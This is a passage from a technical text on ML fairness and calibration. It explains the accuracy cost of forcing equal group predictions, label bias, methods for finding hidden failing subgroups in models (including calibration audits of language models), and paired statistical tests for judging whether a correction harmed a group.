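The corrections described so far aim to make predictions more accurate. Developers also correct predictors to give two groups the same average prediction. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) presents a way to train predictors toward equal group averages. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) limit how far the groups' distributions of predictions can differ but do not require them to be identical, because that requirement can reduce accuracy.

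If the groups' real outcomes differ, the correction removes the gap from the predictions while the real gap remains, which is another way to create a removed signal. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) derive the resulting loss of accuracy in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* and measure it on student records.

### Equal predictions for unequal groups

The *predicted gap* is the average prediction for one group minus the average for the other. Since group bias is the average outcome minus the average prediction,

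difference between the group biases = actual gap − predicted gap.

Suppose three quarters of pupils answer 60% of questions correctly and the rest answer 52% correctly. A correction that keeps the overall average and removes the gap predicts 58% for both groups, which is 2 points too low for the larger group and 6 points too high for the smaller one. This correction raises the difference between the group biases from zero to 8 points, whereas a shared shift left that difference unchanged with simulated survey answers.

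These errors matter in an adaptive tutor, a program that chooses exercises for each pupil. If the tutor offers help when predicted success is below 55%, an average pupil in the weaker group gets help under the accurate prediction of 52% but not under the corrected 58%. Hounzinhin and colleagues add that the tutor would give these pupils exercises that are too hard and stop their practice too early.

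*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar limit for yes-or-no predictions. If a model predicts "yes" equally often in both groups, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates of "yes". This follows from the bound on accuracy in the intensive care example. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have a disease, the error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, and all of those errors could fall on one group.

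Parikh and colleagues tested the stricter requirement that a network's internal representation have the same distribution in both groups. The difference between the group biases grew in all five tabular datasets and both chest X-ray tasks. The gap in error rates grew in four of the tabular datasets but shrank in the fifth and in both X-ray tasks. The researchers had removed half the positive cases from one group to make the true rates differ more, so the effects may be smaller on ordinary data.

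### Building the correction from a group score

The correction that Hounzinhin and colleagues study needs a *group score* s, an estimate of the probability that a person belongs to group 1, based on the same inputs as the prediction. The corrected prediction is

f − (1 − τ) × c × (s − average s), with c = Cov(f, G) / Cov(s, G).

Here f is the base prediction, G is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else, and τ is the fraction of the predicted gap to keep. If group 1 has higher predictions, the formula lowers the prediction for anyone who resembles members of group 1 and raises it for the others. The formula needs group labels for fitting but not for predicting.

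The predicted gap equals Cov(f, G) divided by the product of the group shares, p₀p₁. With τ = 0, subtracting c × s lowers the covariance by c × Cov(s, G), which equals Cov(f, G), so the gap becomes zero. This works for any base predictor and any score that is correlated with the group.

For the best possible predictor, the average outcome given the inputs, the correction raises the mean squared error by

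(1 − τ)² × p₀p₁ × Δ² / ρ²,

where Δ is the predicted gap and ρ is the correlation between the score and actual group membership. Removing half the gap therefore costs a quarter as much as removing all of it. The cost is lowest when s is the true probability q of belonging to group 1 given the inputs, and no other correction based on those inputs can remove the gap more cheaply.

For complete removal, this minimum also equals the variance of the best prediction times its squared correlation with q. The added error can therefore be large even when the inputs reveal little about the group. In one simulation, the inputs explained only 1% of the variance in group membership, but removing the gap increased the error by almost the whole variance of the best prediction. When the groups differed only in ways irrelevant to the outcome, removing the gap added no error.

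### A correction that leaves only a constant

Hounzinhin and colleagues give an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each either −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The outcome is X₁, so the best predictor makes no errors. The probability of belonging to group 1 is

q = 0.5 + 0.2X₁ + 0.2X₁X₂.

The group score leaves out the interaction, so s = 0.5 + 0.2X₁.

| X₁ (the outcome) | X₂ | q | s | Correction using s | Correction using q |
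|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |

The groups are equally large, so p₀p₁ is 0.25. Their average outcomes are 0.4 and −0.4, so Δ is 0.8. For the score s, ρ² is 0.16, and the loss, p₀p₁Δ²/ρ², is 0.25 × 0.64 / 0.16 = 1. For q, ρ² is 0.32 and the loss is 0.5.

With s, the multiplier c is 5, so the correction subtracts 5 × 0.2X₁ = X₁ and predicts 0 for everyone. The outcome's variance is also 1, so the corrected predictor is no better than a constant. The correction based on q changes predictions only where X₂ is 1. Where X₂ is −1, group membership is random, with equal odds, so accurate predictions there don't contribute to the gap.

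Checking the score's calibration would not reveal the problem. Exactly 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 belong to group 1, but some of them have a 90% probability of belonging to it and others have a 50% probability. The group score therefore has grouping loss too. Both corrections leave group biases of 0.4 and −0.4.

### What changes when the base predictor is imperfect

The formula for the increase in mean squared error, and its minimum, hold only for the best possible predictor. For any other predictor, the change includes a second term, 2E[(f − y) × d], where y is the outcome and d is the change in the prediction. This term can be negative. Suppose the base predictor in the example exaggerated the outcome by predicting 3X₁. Its mean squared error would be 4. The correction based on s would again predict 0 for everyone, and the error would fall to 1.

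Removing a gap can therefore improve a predictor that overstates it. But every predictor with no gap, including the corrected one, has a mean squared error at least 0.5 above that of the best predictor.

### Student records with the gap erased

Hounzinhin and colleagues used three sets of student records:

- ASSISTments, an online learning platform, where they grouped schools by their pupils' later results
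- Eedi, with pupils' answers to maths questions, where the groups are pupils eligible for financial support and all others
- OULAD, with data on distance-learning students at the Open University, where they compared students by local deprivation, disability and gender

Their first base model predicts a student's next state, including a running average of results, from the current state. They removed four group-linked directions from the model, which differs from the output correction above. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

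| Groups compared | Actual gap | Original model | Recalibrated for each group | Group directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher- and lower-scoring schools | +5.7 | +5.2 | +6.0 | −0.01 |
| Disadvantaged and other pupils (Eedi) | −8.5 | −8.0 | −8.7 | +0.05 |
| More and less deprived areas | −4.8 | −4.7 | −4.9 | +0.13 |
| Disabled and other students | −2.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −0.01 |

On Eedi, the mean squared error rose from 0.0080 to 0.0695. Removing four random directions raised it to 0.0266, and removing the four in which the data varied least raised it to only 0.0081, so simplifying the model doesn't explain most of the increase. The increase looks especially large because a running average changes slowly and is easy to predict. On OULAD, the error was about 7 to 11 times as large over all weeks, but only 1.5 to 1.7 times in weeks with a new score.

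The formula for lost variance shows why removing some gaps takes more out of a predictor than removing others. On Eedi, the student's state explains only 1.7% of the variance in disadvantage, but removing the gap would take away 95% of the best linear predictor's variance. For gender in OULAD, the state explains 6% of the variance and the loss is about 7%, because the signal for gender has little to do with results.

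### Removing the gap from predictions of the next answer

In a harder test, Hounzinhin and colleagues trained a neural network on each pupil's earlier answers to predict whether the pupil would answer the next question correctly. The table shows four ways of removing the network's predicted gap on Eedi. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the *AUC* is the chance that the network ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one.

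| Method | Predicted gap left | Rise in Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 100% | 0 | 0.719 |
| Erase the group from the network's internal state | 61% | 0.008 | 0.693 |
| Erase it separately for each skill | 43% | 0.010 | 0.685 |
| Retrain with a penalty on the gap | 3% | 0.022 | 0.623 |
| Correct the output with a group score | 3% | 0.021 | 0.642 |

Erasing the group from the internal state leaves much of the gap because the network also uses the skill that the next question tests, and the groups practise different skills. The output correction removes nearly all of the gap but makes the predictions considerably less accurate. The original network's Brier score was only 0.032 lower than that of a model that ranked answers almost at random, and the correction lost about two thirds of that advantage.

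Even before the correction, the network predicted a gap of 4.8 points when the actual gap was 8.2. About a quarter of the pupils are disadvantaged, so if the overall average is right, the network overestimated these pupils' success by about 2.5 points before the correction and 6 points after it. The correction failed to repair the original 2.5-point error and added another 3.5 points.

Differences in accuracy are a separate problem. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that four types of network were worse at ranking the answers of disadvantaged Eedi pupils. Training the networks to keep group information out of their internal features barely changed this difference.

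### Estimating the cost before using the correction

Hounzinhin and colleagues propose an audit that separates fitting from testing:

1. Fit the predictor and the group score on training data.
2. On separate validation data, calculate c and estimate the cost. Give no verdict if the gap is undetectable, the score carries no detectable information about the group, or the estimate is too unstable.
3. Apply the correction to new test data. Measure the cost and check that no more than 20% of the gap remains in either direction.

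The network's settings were chosen on a fourth set of data. On Eedi, the estimate passed the audit in all five splits of the data. The estimated rises in Brier score were 0.018 to 0.023, the measured rises were 0.017 to 0.027, and each measured rise fell inside its interval. However, the intervals were one to two times as wide as the rise, and the splits share classes, so they aren't five independent tests. In one split, the correction overshot and left a reversed gap 21% as large as the original.

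On ASSISTments, the audit gave no verdict in any split, because the group score didn't work for new schools. Using the correction anyway would have raised the Brier score by 0.26 in one split, making the predictions worse than giving every answer a 50% chance.

The audit can't detect when a group score misses part of the signal. In the X₁ example, it accepted the estimate in every simulated run and correctly put the cost of the built correction at about 1, but it didn't show that a better score would halve that cost.

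### When the recorded outcome is biased

The argument against removing a gap assumes that the records measure the right thing. Suppose two groups each have 50 illnesses per 100 people, but doctors record all 50 in the first group and only 40 in the second because they see its members less often. A predictor that matches the records predicts 50 for the first group and 40 for the second. An auditor who compares its predictions with the records finds no bias in either group, even though it underestimates illness in the second by 10 per 100 people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which a predictor likewise stayed calibrated to the biased labels while its predictions moved further from the true ones.

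Removing the gap would give both groups a prediction of 45, which is too low but no longer understates illness in one group relative to the other. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes this reason for requiring equal rates, which applies when someone believes the whole recorded difference is measurement error. A proof in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) shows that requiring equal rates on biased data can recover the best classifier for the true data. The proof assumes that this classifier selects both groups equally often and that there are no borderline cases.

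There is also a case for removing information about the group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) finds that a model is more likely to inherit bias from its labels if its inputs reveal group membership. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) recommend leaving out an input if, given the other inputs, it correlates with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They give the example of location in models that use arrests to predict crime, since arrests also depend on where police patrol.

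Training a model on a better outcome measure can remove the need to equalize group averages. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) audited a commercial health score as a predictor of how many chronic conditions patients have. The score predicted too few conditions in some regions of the data, which contained 50% of the records for Black patients but only 33% of those for White patients. A model trained on healthcare costs made errors in the same regions. When the same type of model was trained on the number of conditions instead, the audit found no such region.

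If no better measure is available but outside evidence suggests the size of the true gap, the correction can keep a gap of that size. If the recorded gap is 10 points and the estimated true gap is 4, τ, the share of the recorded gap that the correction keeps, would be 0.4. For a tutor, the right correction depends on whether disadvantaged pupils' answers understate what they know. If those pupils really know less because they had worse schooling, the tutor needs to predict the gap to help them.

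### Fairness requirements on the decision

Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend predicting each group accurately and applying fairness requirements to the decision. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly favours estimating risk as accurately as possible, then using the same threshold for everyone. A tutor that follows this approach, offering help whenever a student's predicted success falls below a fixed level, gives more help to the group that is behind.

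Accurate predictions alone don't guarantee equal outcomes between groups. Hounzinhin and colleagues simulated a tutor that planned with the simulator's true equations and maximised average knowledge. It left one group 0.51 behind on a scale from 0 to 1, because that group learned less from the same help. With this objective and equal total help, removing the group signal from a learned model made almost no difference. When the objective also penalised a simulated measure of disadvantage, removing the signal lowered average knowledge by 0.02 to 0.12.

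The researchers then set the tutor to narrow the knowledge gap and added *floors*, which required each group's predicted average knowledge to stay at or above its level under the original policy. The gap narrowed by 0.10 to 0.18 and neither group lost knowledge, but the tutor gave 9–14% more help. Without the floors and extra help, the tutor narrowed the gap partly by lowering the knowledge of the group that was ahead. A simple rule that gave extra help to the group that was behind did about as well as the tutor with floors, or better.

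These results come from one simulator, and no real students used the tutor. Recalibrating for each group and enforcing floors require group labels when the tutor makes decisions. The law may restrict the use of these labels, and they can be missing. Eedi, for example, records eligibility for financial support for only 29% of its pupils.

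## Finding failing groups that carry no label

An analyst can compare errors across groups only if the data record group membership. The driving app's records have no column for the bridge, and the air sensors' records have none for dust, so a table of errors by hour or humidity can look fine while the failures continue. Several methods search for failing groups without labels, but their results depend on how they describe each record. In a study of chest X-rays, the group that looked worst was mostly a product of the search method.

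### Why an auditor with the same inputs finds nothing

The obvious approach is to train an auditor on the corrected predictor's residuals, as Multiaccuracy Boost does. But an auditor with the same inputs and the same class of models as the correction will tend to find nothing. Suppose that adding two models from the class always gives another model in the class, as with linear formulas. Let e be the base predictor's residual, r the best correction in the class and h any auditor from it. Then

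E[(e − r − h)²] ≥ E[(e − r)²],

because r + h is also a possible correction, and r is at least as good as any other. No auditor in the class can predict the remaining residuals better than a guess of zero.

One example is the correction that adds one amount for night and another for rain. An auditor that can only add separate amounts for night and rain detects no error, but an auditor that can also use the product of night and rain detects an error in all four combinations of day or night and rain or no rain.

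A more flexible model can't find a group that the inputs don't reveal, such as the bridge drives. To find such a group, the auditor needs new inputs, like the satellite maps and media reports that helped Jaffe and colleagues identify dust events. With images or text, a different representation of the same record can also help, as the autoencoder's summary may have done for Multiaccuracy Boost.

Fresh data helps when the correction has fitted noise. If a correction gives a small group of drives its own constant, the group's average residual on those drives is exactly zero, and any error in the constant shows up only on new drives.

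A hidden group may still be visible in the residuals. After the driving app's −3.2 correction, their histogram has one peak at −0.8 and a smaller one at +7.2, and someone could look up the drives in the smaller peak on a map. Real data are usually too noisy for this, and the largest errors may have other causes. In *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021), almost all the Amazon reviews with the largest errors from a sentiment classifier were mislabelled. One called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of 4 or 5 stars.

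### Searching a representation for regions of high error

d'Eon and colleagues therefore look for many similar records with high errors instead of the worst individual ones. A neural network tends to give similar inputs similar representations in its last hidden layer, so their method, the spotlight, searches that layer for a region where the model does badly. Each record gets the weight

k = max(1 − τ × d², 0),

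where d is the distance from its representation to the centre of the spotlight and τ controls the width. The weight is 1 at the centre and 0 beyond a distance of 1/√τ. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a spotlight wide enough to cover every record.
2. Over 5,000 small steps, move the centre and change the width to raise the weighted average loss. Meanwhile, gradually lower the minimum total weight to a chosen size. Without a minimum, the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst record.
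3. Reduce each record's loss in proportion to its weight, and search again for another region.
4. Examine the records with the highest weights and work out what they have in common.

The researchers set the size of each spotlight to 2% of the records for images and 5% for other data. For a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces, five successive spotlights found faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The method had no information about age or race. In the Amazon reviews, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently labelled negative because its training data were in English.

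The researchers compared the spotlight with ordinary clustering on four datasets. On three of them, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster. The results on chest X-rays were less clear, partly because none of the researchers had expertise in radiology. They also searched for and examined each group in the same data, so the examples don't show how well the groups would generalize to new records.

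The spotlight searches the model's last layer, so it can miss failures in groups that the layer doesn't distinguish. If a bird classifier has learned to recognise backgrounds, its last layer may contain little information about the birds, and no region of that layer will correspond to a type of bird. d'Eon and colleagues warn that finding no significant problem doesn't prove that there is none.

### Generating inputs for described groups

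Searching existing records also fails when a group has too few of them. The researchers tried spotlights as small as 0.1% of the data, but the smallest ones selected records with nothing obvious in common. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, create the missing images instead. Their method, PromptAttack, has four steps:

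1. People who know the application list the properties that might matter and their possible values. For a test on minivans, these were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background.
2. A program selects combinations of values so that every combination of any three properties appears at least once. This reduced 18,720 possible groups of minivans to 1,230.
3. A template turns each combination into a text prompt, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, makes 16 pictures from it.
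4. The classifier labels the pictures, and the program ranks the groups by the median probability assigned to a wrong class. The median keeps a few badly drawn pictures from deciding the result.

One of the strongest prompts was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows. Changing only one property at a time did not mislead it, so an audit that tested colour, weather and viewpoint separately would have missed this failure. Snowplows are often orange and often in snow, and a rear view doesn't show that the minivan has no plough.

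The error rate depended on the classifier. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of the pictures as snowplows, and the newer ConvNeXt-B only 1%, which suggests that most of the pictures did show minivans. But when Metzen and colleagues collected 16 real photographs that matched the prompt, even ConvNeXt-B labelled 6 of them as snowplows. An error rate measured on generated pictures can be far too low, although 16 selected photographs give only a rough estimate.

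Naming rare groups in the prompts produces many more pictures of them. When the researchers asked only for "an image of a car", some of 100 combinations of colour, background and car type made up fewer than one picture in 10,000. When they named each combination in turn, every combination made up at least one picture in 200. They also built classifiers with known errors on 20 of these combinations. With 16 or more pictures per group, PromptAttack ranked the combination that the classifier got wrong at or near the top. This worked well with Stable Diffusion 1.5 but much less well with two later versions, probably because their pictures matched the prompts less closely.

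PromptAttack has no labelling problem as long as the generator draws what the prompt describes. If most pictures for a minivan prompt don't show a minivan, the classifier may be right to reject them, and the method will report a failure that doesn't exist. The method also can't test groups that are hard to describe in words or that the generator can't draw. Someone still has to think of the properties to combine, though not the particular combination that fails.

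Editing real photographs avoids some of these problems. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, cut birds out of their pictures and placed them on new backgrounds. Classifiers were 92.0% accurate on the original pictures of waterbirds on water. Accuracy was 93.2% after he moved the birds to other water backgrounds, but only 40.6% after he moved them to land. Since accuracy didn't fall on the new water backgrounds, the cutting and pasting didn't cause the drop. He had chosen this group before the test using a measure of how closely the evidence about the bird overlaps with the evidence about the background. But only two groups qualified, and picking the less accurate one would have led to the same choice. The method also used background labels, so it exposes a hidden weakness in a known group rather than finding an unknown one.

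### Regions of overconfidence and underconfidence

A correction can't improve every region with high error. If a model gives answers 60% confidence and 60% of them are right, its loss is high but its confidence is accurate. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for regions where the average residual is far from zero. The residual is negative for overconfidence and positive for underconfidence.

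One method trains a small network to place each record in a space with many dimensions. The estimated error at any point is a weighted average of the residuals of nearby training records, with weights that fall off as exp(−distance²/σ²). Training adjusts the network to make the average squared estimate as large as possible. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of question, with average residuals of +0.2 and −0.2. If the network mixes them together, every local average is about 0, and so is the average square. Separating them gives local averages of +0.2 and −0.2, with an average square of 0.04, so training moves records with opposite errors apart.

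The network could learn to place each record so far from all others that every estimate was just that record's own residual. A penalty on having too few neighbours discourages this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose σ and the strength of the penalty by adding the estimated error to the model's confidence on validation records and keeping the settings that give the lowest Brier score.

They first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true errors. In one test, 10,000 records formed three clusters, and the true log-odds were 1 below, equal to, or 1 above the stated ones. A stated confidence of 50% therefore meant a true probability of 27%, 50% or 73%, depending on the cluster. The overall calibration plot looked almost perfect because the errors cancelled. The method received no cluster labels, but its error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

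In the other test, the error rose and fell in stripes across a square:

shift in log-odds = A × sin(2πk × position).

A sets the size of the errors, and k sets how often they change sign. With k = 5, the sign changes every tenth of the way across. The method recovered most patterns well and did worst when the errors were small and changed sign often. At the smallest size, A = 0.2, choosing the settings by Brier score was also unreliable. For two of the five values of k, the chosen settings gave correlations with the true errors that were 0.41 and 0.56 lower than those from the best settings.

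### Why regression on residuals missed the stripes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also trained ordinary neural networks to predict each residual directly from the inputs. This worked at frequencies k = 1 and 2, but at k = 4 and 5 the predictions had close to zero correlation with the true errors, even at the largest error size. None of the networks they tried succeeded at those higher frequencies, including one much larger than the network in their own method.

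The pattern is hard to learn because individual residuals are very noisy. At a stated confidence of 50%, every residual is either +0.5 or −0.5, so guessing zero for all of them gives a mean squared error of 0.25. With A = 1, a network that had learned the true pattern perfectly would still have an error of about 0.22, so learning it lowers the training error by only about 0.03. A network whose output changes too slowly to follow the stripes averages over neighbouring ones, where opposite errors cancel, and predicts roughly zero.

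Local averaging reduces the noise before anyone looks for a pattern. The average of 100 such residuals has a standard error of at most 0.05, which is small compared with errors of up to 0.23. But this calculation takes the map as given, and there is no proof that training produces the right one. The comparison also covers only one artificial pattern with two inputs. Regression would find the stripes too with enough data and a suitable model, but in practice an auditor that regresses on residuals can detect almost nothing while large errors remain.

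### Language models with hidden calibration errors

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied their method to 12 language models on three sets of exam questions and one set of human preferences between answers. They measured calibration error as a smoothed average gap between confidence and accuracy. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the worst region's calibration error was at least 6 points higher than the overall error. They report that these regions contain 41% of the test records on average, but the sizes they list for the same 18 combinations average about 26%.

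The largest of these differences, about 13 points, was for Qwen3-8B judging which of two answers people prefer. The dataset sorts its comparisons into helpfulness and harmlessness, but these categories did not capture the pattern. When the researchers shuffled the training labels and repeated the whole search, they still found a region about 6 points worse than the overall figure, so the search itself can produce part of such a difference.

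The choice of representation also mattered here. Averaging residuals over records with similar internal states in the language model, without learning a new map, mostly showed overconfidence everywhere. It revealed a region worse than the overall figure in 58% of the combinations, versus 80% for the learned map.

### Hidden groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for failing groups in 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus, a dataset with unusually detailed patient records. They trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart on 80% of the images, then used half of the rest to find groups and the other half to test them.

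To find groups, the researchers described each image by the classifier's prediction and by features from CLIP, a separate model trained on ordinary pictures and captions. A clustering method then divided the images into 15 groups without using diagnoses, so a hospital could run it on new, unlabelled images. The researchers defined the groups using one tenth of the data and assigned the test images to them before measuring errors.

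Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups, compared with 80% to 95% across 17 groups defined by recorded properties such as sex, age and other illnesses. In the table, sensitivity is the accuracy on images with an enlarged heart, and specificity is the accuracy on all the others.

| Group | What its images tend to share | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | | 87% | 47% | 94% |
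| A5 | Positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 2% |
| A10 | Pacemakers, positive predictions | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| A9 | Women, tubes and other devices, positive predictions | 77% | 59% | 83% |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% |

Most of group A5's apparent failure comes from the clustering. Because the method groups images partly by the classifier's predictions, it put together images that the classifier had labelled positive. A group with only positive predictions always has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, however good the classifier is. The overall figures imply that roughly 58% of all positive predictions were correct, so the 61% in group A5 is normal for this classifier.

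Group A0 is more worrying because the classifier missed nine in ten of its enlarged hearts. The researchers suggest assessing such patients manually. But the 10% sensitivity is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and sensitivity among all patients with a body mass index above 40 was 47%, the same as overall. Something other than weight must explain most of the misses, so a rule based on weight would flag many of the wrong patients.

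Bissoto and colleagues compared accuracy in each group with accuracy on all other test images, using a statistical adjustment meant to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Accuracy differed in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones. They also looked for recorded properties that were unusually common in each group. Some groups remained unexplained, including two sets of side-view images with similar properties but accuracies of 91% and 85%.

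For the third check, they added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to X-rays, each on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. The search separated all four combinations of line and tag. This shows that it can find a strong pattern, but they did not measure how often it would detect weaker ones or raise false alarms in data without any failing group.

They also retrained the classifier to do better on group A10, which contained many pacemakers. On 200 test images with pacemaker labels, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, a gain this small could be due to chance.

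Replacing CLIP with a version trained on biomedical material gave a similar range of accuracies but different groups. Four of the new groups had links to lung disease, compared with none before, and the link to body mass index disappeared. Searching with several representations therefore gives a better chance of finding a failure than using only one.

### The best model at one hospital and the worst at another

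A hidden group can also mislead people who are choosing between models. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (NeurIPS 2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues examined models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Their average accuracy at the second hospital was still high.

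Salaudeen's method, OODSelect, starts with thousands of models trained on data from the first setting. It then looks for records in the second setting that the best models from the first setting tend to get wrong. The researchers set aside the records that models most often got wrong, because some cases are simply hard. One explanation for the reversal is that a model has learned to associate a marking on one hospital's X-rays with a disease, and misses the disease at hospitals that don't use the marking.

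A model can be worst on three quarters of patients and still be good on average if its losses on those patients are small and its gains on the rest are large. Suppose model A is right for 80% of a group that contains three quarters of the patients, and for 90% of the rest. Model B is right for 82% and 60%. Model A is worse for most patients, but its overall accuracy is 82.5%, compared with 76.5% for model B. The 75% figure, which is the top of a range that starts at 6%, therefore describes how many patients a reversal can affect, not how much worse their predictions are.

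This study concerns whole models, not corrections added to an existing predictor. Picking the correction with the lowest average error from many candidates could cause the same problem, but the study doesn't test that.

### Searching before and after a correction

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar come closest to testing a correction on groups without labels. They found regions where the language models were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, then applied two standard corrections that use only the confidence score, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Both improved calibration overall but often worsened it in the regions that had been well calibrated. A correction based on their map of these regions improved the poorly calibrated ones without harming the others.

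They searched only the uncorrected models, however, so they could have missed regions where a correction created new errors. Searching only the corrected predictor has the opposite drawback, because it doesn't show which errors were already there. A full comparison needs two sets of records that played no part in fitting the correction:

1. On one set, search the errors of the base predictor and then those of the corrected predictor.
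2. Turn every group found in either search into a fixed rule that can assign new records to it.
3. On the other set, measure the errors of both predictors in every group.

The table applies this to two earlier examples, using average residuals. The first four rows are for the correction that adds separate amounts for night and rain, and the last row is for the one that subtracts 3.2 minutes from every drive.

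| Group | Before | After | Unrepaired | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy nights | +4 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dry days | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dry nights | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rainy days | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge drives | +4 | +7.2 | 4 | 3.2 |

A search of the base predictor would find the rainy nights but not the other three combinations of night and rain. If a group's bias changes sign, say from +2 to −3, the correction removed the old error and caused all of the new one.

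Both spotlight searches should use the same representation. If the correction has its own neural network, a region in that network's last layer may not correspond to any region in the base predictor's. Using an outside model such as CLIP for both searches avoids this problem. The spotlight needs only one number for each record, so an analyst can also give it the realized benefit with the sign reversed. It will then search for records that the correction made worse, but it can find the bridge drives only if the representation separates them from the other drives.

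The map of signed errors needs to be trained separately on the errors before and after the correction. Records with similar errors before the correction may have different errors after it, and the first map could place them together, where their new errors could cancel. With clustering, it is better to form the groups once, without using either predictor's outputs. Otherwise, the correction could move records between groups, and the before and after figures would describe different people.

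With PromptAttack, the base and corrected classifiers should label the same generated pictures, so that a difference between them can't come from the pictures. The equivalent test for an air sensor is to blow a known amount of dust into a chamber that holds the sensor and a reference instrument. Comparing the true concentration with the sensor's reading, before and after applying the EPA's formula, would show how much of the error comes from the sensor and how much from the formula.

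## Telling a real group failure from chance

A search for failing groups can turn up dozens whose error seems to have grown after a correction. Some groups would look worse by chance even if the correction had harmed nobody, because each group's average error comes from a limited number of records. An analyst can calculate how large these chance differences tend to be, but the result depends on how many groups the search examined and how it chose the ones it reported.

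### Comparing both predictors on the same records

The simplest test averages the realized benefit over all the records in a group. The benefit on each record is the difference between the two predictors' errors, so this is a paired comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons for language models that have answered the same questions.

Pairing reduces noise because a record that is hard for one predictor is usually hard for the other:

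Var(benefit) = Var(base error) + Var(corrected error) − 2 × Cov(base error, corrected error).

Suppose each predictor's absolute error has a variance of 2.5 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the benefit is then 2.5 + 2.5 − 4 = 1. If the analyst measured each predictor's error on a separate sample, the covariance term would be zero and the variance would be 5. The analyst would then need five times as many records for each predictor to reach the same precision.

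In the driving app, the noise can cancel completely. If a bridge drive takes longer than the original estimate, subtracting 3.2 minutes from that estimate adds exactly 3.2 minutes to the absolute error, whether the drive ran 1 minute over or 20.

However, the paired test measures only how much the correction changes the error. If the correction leaves a group's error unchanged, the average benefit is zero and the test shows no effect. To detect the remaining failure, the analyst has to test whether the group's average residual after the correction differs from zero.

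Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, use pairing to decide whether to adopt a new confidence score for a language model's answers. Their rule works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it, for each prompt, by

1 − s × D/B,

where D is the new score's squared error minus the old one's, B is the largest possible difference, and s is the fraction of the stake at risk. The rule averages the results for several values of s and, with one candidate and a 5% level, adopts the new score if the stake reaches 20. If the new score is no better than the old one, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. This holds for any number of prompts.

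The result still depends on which records enter the test. A correction that Dey and colleagues refitted for harder maths problems lowered a Llama model's squared error by 0.0063 overall but raised it by 0.0046 on the Prealgebra problems. A paired test on all the problems together favours the refitted correction.

### How many records a group needs

Before running a test, an analyst can work out how many records it needs. If each record contributes one difference, Miller's formula becomes

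n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / (change to detect)².

The 1.96 sets the *level* of the test at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when the true change is zero. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a change of the stated size. For a mean change of 0.2 and paired differences with a standard deviation of 1, this gives

n = 7.85 × 1 / 0.04 ≈ 196.

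All 196 records have to come from the group. If the group makes up 10% of the population, a random sample needs about 1,960 records, and if it makes up 1%, about 19,600. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many records. An analyst who can identify the group's members in advance can sample them directly and avoid collecting most of the records from outside the group.

### Records that share a site or a person

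The formula assumes independent records, but two records from one air sensor share its faults and surroundings, and two from one patient reflect the same physiology. The second record therefore adds less information than one from a new sensor or patient. If each person supplies 10 records and the changes within a person have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of records grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, from 196 to about 725, or 73 people.

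Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of the average score was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he accounted for some questions sharing a passage. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

A *cluster bootstrap* handles this by resampling whole sites or people:

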